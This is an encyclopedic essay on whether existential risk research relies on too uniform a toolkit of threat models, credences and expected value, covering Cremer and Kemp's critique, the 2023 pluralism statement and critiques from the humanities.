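# Methodological and Epistemic Diversity in Existential Risk Research

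## What existential risk research is and which tools it shares

Existential risk research is the academic study of how humanity might go extinct or, on wider definitions, permanently lose its chance of a good future. Most people in the field also study global catastrophic risks, which are disasters that would kill or ruin a large part of the world's population, whether or not the survivors recovered. The usual subjects are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. The field is small and young, and many of its members call it existential risk studies. Many also use similar methods. They study hazards one at a time, assign probabilities to them and compare options by expected value, often considering effects on the very distant future. Critics think this shared approach determines in advance which questions people ask and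 whose knowledge counts. Defenders answer that researchers need common standards to compare claims and identify bad ones.

### From a 2002 paper to a handful of centres

Scientists and novelists worried about the end of humanity long before it became a field of research. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in the early 1980s Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities might darken the sky after a nuclear war. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, dates its start as a unified field to 2002, when Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* came out. Earlier authors had mostly studied one threat each. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, grouped the threats together and counted the loss of humanity's future as well as the deaths. His second landmark paper, *Existential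 Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), refined the classification and argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in the risk has enormous expected value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the field, count 1,046 citations of the two papers.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, whom he tried to shield from the ordinary pressures of academic life. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Cambridge centre in 2012. The two centres had close ties from the start. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*), Price soon approached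 the Oxford institute about joint funding, and their first application went to the European Research Council.

Most of the field's growth came with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The movement brought donors and recruits to the field after 2009. Beard and Torres guess that "maybe a significant majority" of the field's scholars were longtermist effective altruists at the time of writing, but they give no count.

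Both of the field's main Oxford centres had closed by 2026. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, which had worked since 2018 on how to do the most good in impartial terms, closed at the end of July 2025. The Cambridge centre survives, with S.M. Amadae as its new director in May 2026 (University of Cambridge, *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, also survives. Critics treat Bostrom's circle as the source of the field's uniformity, but Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* reports that Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform" from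 the university.

### What counts as an existential risk

The founders and their successors have never settled on one definition. The main candidates are these:

- Bostrom, 2002: a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.
- Bostrom, 2013: a risk of premature extinction of such life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.
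- Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, 2015: an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.
- Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020): a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.
- The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page: a risk that threatens the existence of our entire species.
- Adrian Currie, a philosopher: a threat to some thing's existence, where the thing may be a species or a culture.

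Definitions of a global catastrophic risk also vary. A common one requires the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage. Most definitions would include the Black Death.

The choice of definition affects which futures count as existential catastrophes. Suppose people live sustainably and equitably on Earth for another billion years but make no major technological progress. This would be a triumph by the Cambridge page's definition but an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's, as Cremer and Kemp point out, because his fuller classification of 2013 measures potential by "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that Bostrom's definition missed a different case, in which a world tyranny oppresses everyone for a long time and then collapses, leaving humanity free to carry on. They used expected value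 in their definition to include it. Their version does not specify what is valuable, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that this makes it neutral, since an analyst still has to decide what is valuable before deciding which futures count as losses, and may do so without telling anyone. They also ask how large a "large fraction" is, and nobody has given a figure.

A different objection comes from the humanities. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk needlessly high, so that a disaster could cause suffering on a planetary scale and still fall into a lesser category. The definitions also affect how people read risk estimates. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance is for existential catastrophe, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower category.

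### The three parts of the toolkit

The field's shared toolkit can mean the methods, statistical habits and philosophical assumptions that a researcher needs to get funded, hired, published or listened to. It has modelling, statistical and philosophical parts.

The modelling part is the threat model, which covers one hazard at a time. A researcher picks a cause, traces the steps from it to a catastrophe and looks for a step to block. In nuclear winter, war causes firestorms, the firestorms put soot into the stratosphere, and the soot leads to famine. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of causes. They see it in the layout of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The book groups risks into those from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. The approach gave the young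 field a clear programme of work, but it depends on there being few routes to disaster, each simple enough to model.

Disaster researchers split a risk further into the hazard, which is what could do harm, the vulnerability, which is why it would do harm, and the exposure, which is who or what stands in its way. For a supervolcano, the eruption is the hazard, farming that fails when sunlight drops is the vulnerability, and the exposure comes from the sky dimming over fields around the world. The split matters because people who start a threat model from the hazard tend to overlook small shocks. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy, point to historical studies in which a minor shock brought down an already fragile society.

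The statistical part starts with credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.55. Bayesian updating is the rule for changing credences when evidence arrives. Suppose a virologist has a credence of 10% that a new strain spreads through the air, and then it tests positive on a test that detects 90% of strains that do but is also positive for 20% of those that do not. Out of 100 such strains, 9 would spread through the air and test positive, and 18 would test positive without spreading that way, so her credence should rise to 9 in 27, or one third. If her credence had started at zero, no test result could have changed it, which is why Bayesians will not give a credence of zero to any possible outcome, however outlandish.

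A forecast is a credence about whether an observable event will happen by a stated date, such as "a 2% chance that a state uses a nuclear weapon in war next year", so that people can score it afterwards. Estimates of existential risk take the same form, but if the worst happens, nobody will be left to score them. The estimates come from expert surveys, simple models that assume a fixed pattern of damage, and sometimes one author's best guess. Even researchers in the field disagree about these guesses. In 2003 Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the century at about 50%. Beard and Torres consider this figure "of little scientific or academic value", though they grant that it drew attention to the subject.

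Expected value belongs to the philosophical part. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A vaccination campaign that is certain to save 1,000 lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives. A project with a one in a thousand chance of averting a pandemic that would kill ten million has the higher expected value, at 10,000 lives. Longtermism extends the sum into the far future. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations the right option is the one with the best expected long-run effects. Jason Matheney's low estimate, for a humanity that never leaves Earth, is 10¹⁶ future people. If that is right, and if every future life counts as much as a present one, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of ten billion lives, and a donor should fund that over almost any number of malaria nets.

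Bostrom carried this further in a passage that Beard and Torres quote. He assumed a future of 10⁵⁴ years of conscious life, gave that figure a 1% chance of being correct, and concluded that even a tiny cut in existential risk, of 10⁻¹⁸ percentage points, would be worth 100 billion times as much as saving a billion people. Multiplying these numbers actually gives about 10³² years of life, roughly ten billion times more than he claimed. The slip, if it is one, doesn't change his conclusion. People worry about the method because, once the future is that large, the other inputs barely affect the answer. Philosophers discuss this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet and, by the same calculation, you should hand it over however sure you are that he is lying. Others reject the premise about future people. Jan Narveson held that utilitarians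 are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

In practice, researchers use these tools together, with a threat model to describe a route to disaster, credences to express how likely it is, and expected value to rank it against other risks. Effective altruists usually also consider how neglected, tractable and important a problem is, which led many of them to focus on the safety of advanced AI and on engineered pandemics. Cremer and Kemp use the term "techno-utopian approach" for the field's founding framework, which combines longtermist ethics with belief in a technologically enhanced posthuman future. Many researchers use only some of these tools. A volcanologist, for example, can build a threat model without having a view about the far future.

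### Four kinds of diversity

People who say the field needs more diversity may mean any of four things, and arguments often shift from one meaning to another.

Methodological diversity is variety in the techniques for gathering and analysing evidence, such as simulation, archival history, interviews and forecasting tournaments. Epistemic diversity is variety in what people know and assume, what they count as evidence and what they accept as a good explanation. Two people can share every technique and still differ epistemically, as in disputes over the "doomsday argument". In this argument, you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, your place in the order is 500 times more probable than if the total is 100 trillion, so even odds between the two totals become 500 to 1 in favour of the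 smaller one, which means an earlier end for humanity. This is the same Bayesian step as the virologist's, but people dispute whether they may regard themselves as a random draw at all. Beard and Torres report wide acceptance inside the field and general scepticism outside it.

Diversity of ethical values means differences in researchers' views about what would make a catastrophe bad and which futures are worth having. Demographic diversity means differences in their sex, class, nationality, and where they live and work. A group can easily have one of these, or a diversity of methods, without the others. The Future of Humanity Institute combined at least four disciplines within a single university, while a team from six continents could all be total utilitarians with the same statistical training.

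Cremer and Kemp make several of these arguments together. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 members who responded were male. They add that most of the field is based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. In the same chapter, they call the field's risk models crude. All of this may be right, but the survey of philosophers is not evidence that a volcano model is crude, and a better model would not make the field's ethics more representative. Cremer and Kemp concede that the number of people who hold a moral view does not show whether it is correct. Their case for wider representation is that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which view is right.

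### Requirement without a rule

No journal or centre has published a rule that researchers must use expected value. If the field does require this toolkit, it does so by favouring people and work that use it. The Global Priorities Institute described its tools as those of "especially philosophy, economics and psychology", which would probably have discouraged an anthropologist from applying for a job there. A donor who scores proposals by tractability and importance will struggle to assess one that estimates neither. A referee can ask for a probability where the author meant to explain a mechanism, and the author may supply one to get the paper published. Audiences also favour work that gives probabilities, since a minister's briefing has room for an estimate like "one in six" but not for a long account of how food systems fail.

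These filters are plausible, but their effects are hard to measure because the people they turn away leave few traces. Testing whether equally good work does worse without the toolkit would require the rejected applications and some way of counting the people who never applied. Beard and Torres suggest that researchers may have held back criticism for fear of sending money elsewhere, but they do not document cases. Selecting for tools also differs from selecting for conclusions. The Global Priorities Institute's own publication list includes David Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward", which challenges the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, and his "Against the Singularity Hypothesis".

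If the filters are real and strong, two separate charges might follow. The first is that a uniform toolkit narrows the questions a field asks, and the evidence for that would be a record of what the field studies, what it turns down and which disciplines are missing. The second is that a uniform toolkit makes the answers worse. A list of topics can't establish this, so testing it requires answers that somebody can check: forecasts with known outcomes, formal models of how groups go wrong, and the experience of other sciences that settled on one method. The two charges are usually linked through correlated error, because people who share assumptions tend to be wrong in the same direction and their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. But a field might ask only a few questions and answer them well because everyone can check everyone else's work, while other disciplines study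 the questions it leaves out.

Bostrom once criticised the priorities of academia as a whole, observing that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. The complaint was fair, but it gave no reason to doubt the research on dung beetles.

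## The case that a uniform toolkit narrows the questions

Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk* in late 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. The revised version by Cremer and Kemp came out as a book chapter in September 2024. It makes the first of the two charges, that a shared toolkit narrows what a field asks, though the steps of the argument lie scattered through fifty pages that also deal with ethics and democracy. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

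1. The field defines an existential catastrophe by the future value that it would destroy.
2. Since the future could hold far more value than the present, a disaster that humanity recovers from counts for very little beside one that it doesn't.
3. Researchers therefore look for single hazards that could do the unrecoverable kind of damage.
4. They give each hazard a probability and rank the ways of reducing it by expected value.
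5. The questions left at the top of the list ask how likely each of a few hazards is to end everything, and what would cheaply make it less likely.

### Where the narrowing happens

Ord tries to keep the first step neutral by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He proposes that humanity first bring the risks down to a safe level and then work out its values in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply, as they do to the expected-value definition, that somebody must first choose which losses count. They grant that almost no one wants to live in a nuclear winter, so a few threats qualify on any view. But Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, and they ask why someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality should agree. A commenter on Cremer and Kemp's forum post announcing the paper replied bluntly that 48.6% of children would die in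 a future without industry.

At the second step, the arithmetic that ranks preventing extinction above buying malaria nets also ranks it above preventing lesser catastrophes. On Matheney's estimate of the future population, a one in ten million chance of extinction outweighs the certain deaths of 800 million people, a tenth of everyone alive, provided the survivors would recover. Cremer and Kemp think nobody can assume they would. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and whether a single catastrophe can permanently redirect human history is, in Cremer and Kemp's view, one of history's great unanswered questions.

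They attribute this sharp line to the value-based definition, but that seems only half right. A definition based only on the survival of the species also draws a sharp line, because a species either survives or it doesn't. Including the astronomical future increases how much is lost when that line is crossed.

Most of the narrowing seems to happen at the third step. The definition classifies outcomes, but researchers also use it to classify causes, calling a pandemic or an asteroid "an existential risk" as if the outcome were a property of the hazard. The first two steps don't require this, since an extinction with four causes is just as bad as an extinction with one. But once researchers set out to find a hazard that could kill everyone by itself, they need a story about how it would do so, which Cremer and Kemp call a "kill mechanism". Cremer and Kemp think this search favours hazards about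 which little is known, and warn that a field that searches this way "will end up writing science fiction". Stories about the climate have to fit decades of measurements, but when they wrote, very little limited the stories about a kind of AI that nobody had built.

Cremer and Kemp say little about a respectable reason for the same pattern. If scientists know one hazard well enough to be confident that it will leave survivors, and can't say the same of another, the unfamiliar one does deserve a higher probability of extinction. But not understanding a hazard is a poor reason to be confident that it would cause extinction or that it wouldn't. Cremer and Kemp are more convincing when they say that a judgement resting on so much speculation will partly reflect the imagination and preferences of whoever makes it.

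### Two questions about climate change

Cremer and Kemp's main example is a question that researchers in the field have often asked: "Is climate change an existential risk?" Several publications without peer review, one of them a Google Doc, concluded that it is not. Cremer and Kemp call the question naive. They would instead ask how much climate change raises the overall likelihood of human extinction in a world with particular structures and weaknesses, and by which plausible pathways.

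The two questions call for different research. To answer the first, a researcher looks for a lethal mechanism. She estimates the worst plausible warming, works out where people could no longer grow food or survive outdoors, and checks whether anyone would be left. Once she finds one habitable region with a few million people in it, she can answer "no" and stop.

To answer the second, she needs to know about the world in which the warming happens, including who has nuclear weapons, how grain gets from one country to another, and what governments do when harvests fail. She also has to study the responses to warming, such as the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Spraying by itself doesn't look like a global catastrophe. But suppose governments have used it to hide several degrees of warming when a nuclear war or a solar flare knocks the system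 out for years. The hidden warming then arrives very fast, which climate researchers call a "termination shock", and hits people already dealing with the other disaster. A study of warming alone or nuclear war alone would miss this.

The answer to the first question can be "no" while the answer to the second is still worth worrying about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that nuclear war ends humanity this century is 1 in 1,000, and that drought and migration caused by warming make such a war a tenth more likely. Warming then adds 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, to the total risk without killing everyone by itself. A researcher who stopped at "no" would have recorded that contribution as zero, although it falls within the range of 0 to 0.05% per century that Cremer and Kemp cite as a best guess for all natural hazards together.

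The obstacle here is the difficulty of estimation, not expected value itself. Ranking a climate policy by its effect on extinction requires the change in the total probability, which is the quantity in the second question. A consistent user of the method would have asked for it from the start. But the pathways run through politics and trade, few people would seriously put a number on them, and an option without a number tends to drop out of a ranking.

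This is awkward for Cremer and Kemp as well. Answering "how much" requires a quantity, and elsewhere in the chapter they distrust subjective probabilities of this kind because numbers make personal guesses look scientific. Their question also sets no clear limit on what to study. Inequality, bad schools and corrupt ports presumably all raise the likelihood of extinction a little, so the field could end up studying almost everything. They suggest a plausibility threshold to exclude fanciful risks, but it would not exclude plausible factors with small effects. The second half of their question, about pathways, is less affected by these problems, since a researcher can trace how a termination shock would work without claiming to know its probability.

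### Technology as a fixed background

Cremer and Kemp also accuse the techno-utopian approach of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path whatever people decide. They say researchers in the field rarely ask how to stop dangerous inventions, even though most of the risk in the field's own estimates comes from technology. Ord puts existential risk over the next century at one in six, which is hundreds of times the best guess for natural hazards.

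Cremer and Kemp find three different grounds for the omission. Bostrom proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture", by which humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development stops altogether. Other writers think military and economic competition will ensure that somebody builds any technology that offers a large strategic advantage. Many effective altruists doubt that campaigning for a ban would work. Only the first of these is determinism in anything like the full sense, as Cremer and Kemp admit, but they say the practical result is the same. If the technology will come regardless, researchers are left to study how to make it safe and in what order to build things, and they stop asking who profits from it and who could refuse it.

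The field's usual proposal is differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could identify the dangerous inventions decades in advance, and why fine-tuning the pace of many connected technologies across the world should be easier than banning a few.

Their historical evidence that people can refuse a technology is thin. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and after a 1976 convention banned hostile weather modification, research into it seems to have dwindled. That is a real case of restraint, though states give up a weapon more easily when it doesn't work very well. They also point out that early factory owners chose steam engines over water mills, which were cheaper to run and more reliable, because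 an engine could stand in a city full of people desperate for work. This shows that the better machine doesn't always win, but the owners' choice also looks a lot like the competitive pressure they want to play down.

One commenter replying on the forum couldn't see how Cremer and Kemp could want to halt technologies and also oppose strong global governance, since the United States, China and Russia were unlikely to all give up a military advantage unless some authority held them to it. On this account, people in the field did think about the politics, and they treated AI progress as inevitable because they were sceptical about world government. Another commenter had regularly seen proposals inside the community to stop or regulate AI. By 2023, even a critic of the field's narrowness complained only that it had been late to take up the idea of pausing AI.

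The same disagreement appears in the dispute over Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention will by default devastate civilisation. Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a remedy, including "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Cremer and Kemp treat this as a failure to ask about response risk, the danger that a response does more harm than the threat it addresses. Several commenters objected that Bostrom makes the argument conditional on a hypothesis he isn't sure of, and that he discusses at length how despots could abuse such a system. Cremer and Kemp answered that he had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, so what mattered was how readers would take it. The commenters read Bostrom more accurately, since he plainly did ask whether his remedy was dangerous. But he dismissed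 the alternative of giving up the technology as "hardly realistic", and Cremer and Kemp want somebody to study that judgement.

### How dominant the approach is

This would not matter much if only a few people worked this way. Cremer and Kemp's best-known evidence that the approach is dominant is a citation count from Google Scholar on 10 May 2021. Bostrom's two papers had 1,046 citations, while a 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas, which proposed studying vulnerabilities and exposures as well as hazards, had 24. Cremer and Kemp call this "an imperfect comparison".

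The citation comparison is more imperfect than it looks, because the papers differ so much in age. The older Bostrom paper had been out for about 19 years and the newer one for about 8, so they averaged about 39 citations per paper per year. The 2018 paper averaged about 9 a year in less than three years. On a yearly basis, the gap shrinks from 44:1 to a little over 4:1, and papers often take several years to reach their peak citation rate. Citing a paper also doesn't imply agreement with it, and Cremer and Kemp's own critique adds to Bostrom's total. So the count can show that his papers were the common reference point in 2021, but not that they determined what the citing authors studied. To test that, someone would have to read a sample of the papers published since 2018 and record which framework guided each one's choice of question.

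A footnote on funding in the same chapter is arguably stronger evidence than a count of references, because what a donor pays for bears more directly on the charge. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks more generally. Nearly 90% of that money went to two specific hazards. However, this is only one donor, though a very large one, and not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. A grant filed under biosecurity could also pay for the kind of work on social vulnerability that the critics want.

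Cremer and Kemp's third piece of evidence is their own experience of having the paper reviewed. The published preprint was version 28, and more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. According to Cremer's post, some reviewers denied that a techno-utopian approach existed or that it dominated, then tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars said in private that criticizing central figures could lose an institution its funding. Cremer added that she did not know whether the fear was justified.

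Funders replied in the thread. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, offered to find money for critical work, another grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against its authors, and a third commenter wrote that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These assurances don't contradict Cremer's account, because a researcher who expects punishment will avoid a topic even if no funder meant to punish anyone. Promises made after publication also don't show how many papers people had already decided not to write. Other commenters later asked whether the reviewers had been reacting to Émile Torres, by then a fierce public opponent of longtermism, who had worked with Kemp on an early draft. Cremer replied that the people she described had not known about that draft. Her account is one side's testimony about one paper,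 but it describes a filter in operation, which Beard and Torres had only guessed at.

### What the replies concede and what they don't

The most common reply is that hardly anyone holds the whole techno-utopian approach. Cremer and Kemp accept this. They present the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real cases resemble to different degrees, and compare it to capitalism, which people can sensibly discuss although no two capitalist countries are alike. The comparison is fair, but using an ideal type makes it hard to say what would count against their claim, because a longtermist with no interest in posthumans becomes only a variation on the type. The charge that a uniform toolkit narrows the questions would be easier to test without the ideal type. A researcher can sort risks by hazard and rank them by expected value without any opinion on digital minds, and if sorting by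 hazard narrows the questions researchers ask, it narrows hers too.

A more specific reply is that the toolkit already has a place for the second climate question. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord distinguishes direct risks from "risk factors", which make a catastrophe more likely without causing it, and that he thinks some spending on risk factors is justified. They respond that he still puts direct risks first, and that nobody can draw the distinction reliably. Unaligned AI counts as a direct risk, they say, though the phrase covers many routes to disaster, some surely less direct than others. They propose that the field include more of what Ord calls risk factors. This is a smaller complaint than the one they began with, because if researchers using the toolkit rank a question too low, they can correct the ranking without giving up their tools.

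Several readers thought the paper attempted too much. A commenter called Rubi found it "poorly argued", with assertions in place of arguments, and asked how more than twenty reviewers had failed to supply a single case for differential technological development. The authors replied that such cases existed but lacked peer-reviewed support, and that readers should treat the paper as something like a research agenda, a list of open questions on which it mostly took no side. They also said that they were both longtermists, that nobody had to abandon the techno-utopian approach, and that the authors they criticised had not prevented anyone from using other frameworks. They wanted the field to stop pressing everyone else into it. This position is reasonable, though milder than much of the chapter.

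Another objection is that they mix up ethics and method. One commenter, who makes grant recommendations, argued that a wide range of moral views would lead to much the same work. The commenter thought that, for many practical purposes, a techno-utopian would make the same decisions as someone who has no interest in transhumanism, wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and cares about future generations only 1% as much as about the present one.

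A rough calculation supports the commenter's claim that a moderate person should still care a great deal about extinction. With lifespans of 80 years, 100,000 years is 1,250 generations of eight billion, or ten trillion people. If each counts 1% as much as someone alive now, together they count as 100 billion. Adding the eight billion alive now makes extinction about 135 times as bad as a disaster that kills 800 million people and leaves the rest to recover. With Matheney's 10¹⁶ future people at full weight, it is more than twelve million times as bad. At 135 to 1, a one in a hundred chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity matters more than a one in 20,000 chance of extinction. Such disasters are then worth studying for their own sake, whereas at twelve million to one they matter mainly for what they might lead to. The ethics therefore affects the questions, so Cremer and Kemp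 had some reason to treat the two together, even though their first recommendation is to study the science of extinction separately from the ethics.

Researchers with different moral views may still ask the same questions. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American research group, has published a statement in favour of pluralism that concentrates on moral views. Its example is *Greening the Universe*, a paper by GCRI research associate Andrea Owe. Owe is an ecocentrist, meaning that she takes the flourishing of ecosystems, not human welfare, as the ultimate goal. She argues that humanity should spread living ecosystems across the cosmos and must first avoid global catastrophe to do so. Her view of what has value is about as far from utilitarianism as such a view can be. Yet she shares the utilitarians' concern for distant places and times and their wish to do as much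 good as possible, and she arrives at the same near-term goal of avoiding catastrophe. When Owe writes with colleagues who disagree with her, they leave the moral dispute out of the paper and discuss the risks.

That suggests the field could include quite exotic moral views without changing its research questions, as long as those views also called for maximising something over astronomical distances. GCRI acknowledges that some ethical positions imply catastrophe is relatively unimportant and that some even favour increasing the risk. It rejects the latter but still thinks people can learn from considering them.

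### The 2023 statement on pluralism

In May 2023 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre held a four-day workshop on pluralism, where some of the participants wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). Its eighteen signatories included Gideon Futerman, its main author; SJ Beard of the Cambridge centre; Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute; David Thorstad of the Global Priorities Institute; Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's existential risk initiative; and Erica Thompson of University College London. Neither Cremer nor Kemp signed, but only workshop participants could, so their absence is not evidence of their views. Sandberg's and Thorstad's signatures show that by 2023 the demand for other methods had support inside the Oxford institutes that critics regard as the source of the uniformity.

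The signatories give four reasons:

- Evidence about existential risk is so sparse that nobody can make a decisive case for one approach, so the field should hedge its bets and pursue several. They add that creativity does better in mixed communities.
- Disagreement can produce ideas that none of the participants would have reached alone, and it guards against settling too early on one course of action.
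- Reducing risk is largely political, and people with different reasons can still support the same measure. A broader community can therefore build broader coalitions.
- Nobody knows which ethical theory is right, so several should have a hearing.

Only the first two arguments directly concern which questions a field studies. A coalition needs people to agree on an action, and they might do so without anyone studying anything new. The argument from moral uncertainty supports a variety of values but has little bearing on methods. Hedging is the strongest of the four. If ten people already work on one threat model, an eleventh will probably add less than the first person to try a different starting point, even if the original model is somewhat more likely to be right. That doesn't mean every starting point deserves a researcher. John Halstead, who had written at length on climate risk, objected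 in the comments that everyone already favours some diversity and that the signatories never say how much or which kinds.

The notes to the declaration describe the signatories' disagreements in more detail than its main text does. The signatories differ on how important probabilistic forecasts are, how far a single case study counts as evidence, and whether worries about tipping points and unknown feedbacks count as evidence. They also disagree about how much to rely on a few decision-makers updating their personal credences. People who disagree on these points will pick different projects because they expect different kinds of work to yield evidence.

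Futerman named some of the missing projects when commenters pressed for examples. Researchers could start from society's vulnerabilities instead of from hazards. They could map how disasters cascade into one another and look for the best place to interrupt them, or study the organisations that produce the most risk and how to weaken them. Someone could write a conservative political philosophy of existential risk in the tradition of Edmund Burke. Futerman attributed the neglect to the way the community is organised, which he said gives such work no room to develop. But in the same thread he pointed to two "classic works" from the Cambridge side of the field that had begun the first of these projects five years earlier. One was the 2018 paper with 24 citations. Research on vulnerability had been published, but few people had followed it up by 2021.

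The signatories admit that pluralism has drawbacks. Building such a community takes time and money that could go to other things. The most influential people would have to give up some of their influence, and the signatories want funding power spread beyond a few donors. They also expect more conflict and slower agreement within the field, including on priorities. Slower agreement is a considerable drawback for people who believe that a catastrophe may be close. The signatories think pluralism is worth all these drawbacks, but they don't estimate how large any of them would be.

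A commenter who knew the Cambridge centre's internal discussions raised a problem that the declaration leaves out. In the commenter's view, the centre had partly succeeded in its aim of making room for unorthodox approaches. But some of the unorthodox groups were far more activist than others, and outsiders came to assume that the whole centre shared the activists' outlook, although much of the staff was indifferent to it or disagreed. The quieter dissenters then found it harder to be heard. Futerman agreed that this was a tension and hoped that spreading funding more widely would help.

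## The case for knowledge from outside the usual disciplines

Some critics, mostly from literary studies, Indigenous studies and political theory, argue that people know things about catastrophe in forms that the field's shared methods can't accommodate. This is a stronger complaint than saying that researchers have neglected a hazard or underrated a risk factor, which they could correct without changing how they work. A historian's account of how neighbours became killers, a people's memory of losing its homeland, and a citizen's refusal to accept a danger on behalf of others all lack probabilities. Some of what these critics offer is evidence about how catastrophes unfold. The rest concerns what is worth protecting or who should decide, and an objection that succeeds against the evidence may not apply to those claims at all.

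### What the humanities count as an ending

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods came to existential risk from literature and environmental studies. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021) that criticises Bostrom's high bar, they repeat the search behind his remark about dung beetles. In March 2020, the Scopus database still had far more papers on dung beetles (2,103) than on human extinction (100). But they also found 7,166 results for "genocide" and 138,280 for "extinction". In JSTOR, which mostly holds humanities and social science research, "genocide" alone returned 43,926. They conclude that existential risk researchers have ignored a huge body of research because they search only for their own field's terms.

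The counts are rough, partly because psychologists use "extinction" for the fading of a conditioned response, as Schuster and Woods point out. Their JSTOR search also returned 66,809 results for "human extinction", half as many as for "extinction" alone, probably because it picked up any article containing both words. The genocide figures are harder to dismiss, but their relevance here depends on how genocide relates to extinction.

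Bostrom's 2002 classification treats genocide as a local terminal risk rather than an existential one, because it destroys one people and not all of humanity. Schuster and Woods reply that those who commit genocide want to change the human condition permanently by eliminating some ways of being human, which fits Bostrom's own definition of existential risk because it includes the permanent loss of potential. They add that if people can set out to destroy whole peoples, nothing in the human condition rules out their trying to destroy everyone.

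The argument about lost potential works only if humanity's potential includes the variety of its peoples. Bostrom measures potential by technological maturity, which humanity could reach after losing any one people. Historical records can't settle that disagreement, because it is about values, but they can help assess the argument about human capacities, which is factual. Perpetrators of genocide have generally wanted their own group to survive, so genocide differs from human extinction in more than scale. Still, anyone estimating the chance that a group will release an engineered plague has to guess how people behave inside organisations that plan mass killing, who refuses orders, and how long outsiders take to intervene. Historians of genocide have studied all three in real cases.

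Schuster and Woods also object to a graph in Bostrom's 2013 essay. It shows world population climbing steadily since 1900, with a caption remarking that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". The graph is correct about population, but a graph of the number of Yiddish speakers over the same years would look very different. Scholars in the humanities can ask what has ended when a people is gone but the population keeps growing. Estimating a probability doesn't raise that question, because researchers have to choose what to count before they start.

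They are less fair when they suggest that nobody in the field has studied how animal extinctions bear on human ones. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall checked their upper bound on natural extinction risk against extinction rates among mammals. But extinction rates provide little information about how species die out, and conservation biologists know a good deal about how a population reduced by one pressure succumbs to another.

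*Calamity Theory* also has a narrower target than its tone suggests. Woods acknowledged in an interview on The Good Robot, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, that many people in the field now do policy-relevant risk analysis without Bostrom's extreme model. The book concentrates on the original philosophy because that is what reaches newspapers and YouTube lectures.

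### Whose world, and who has already lost one

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) argue that popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe claims to speak for humanity but is really concerned with "securing white futures". They contrast it with the futures that Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour have imagined.

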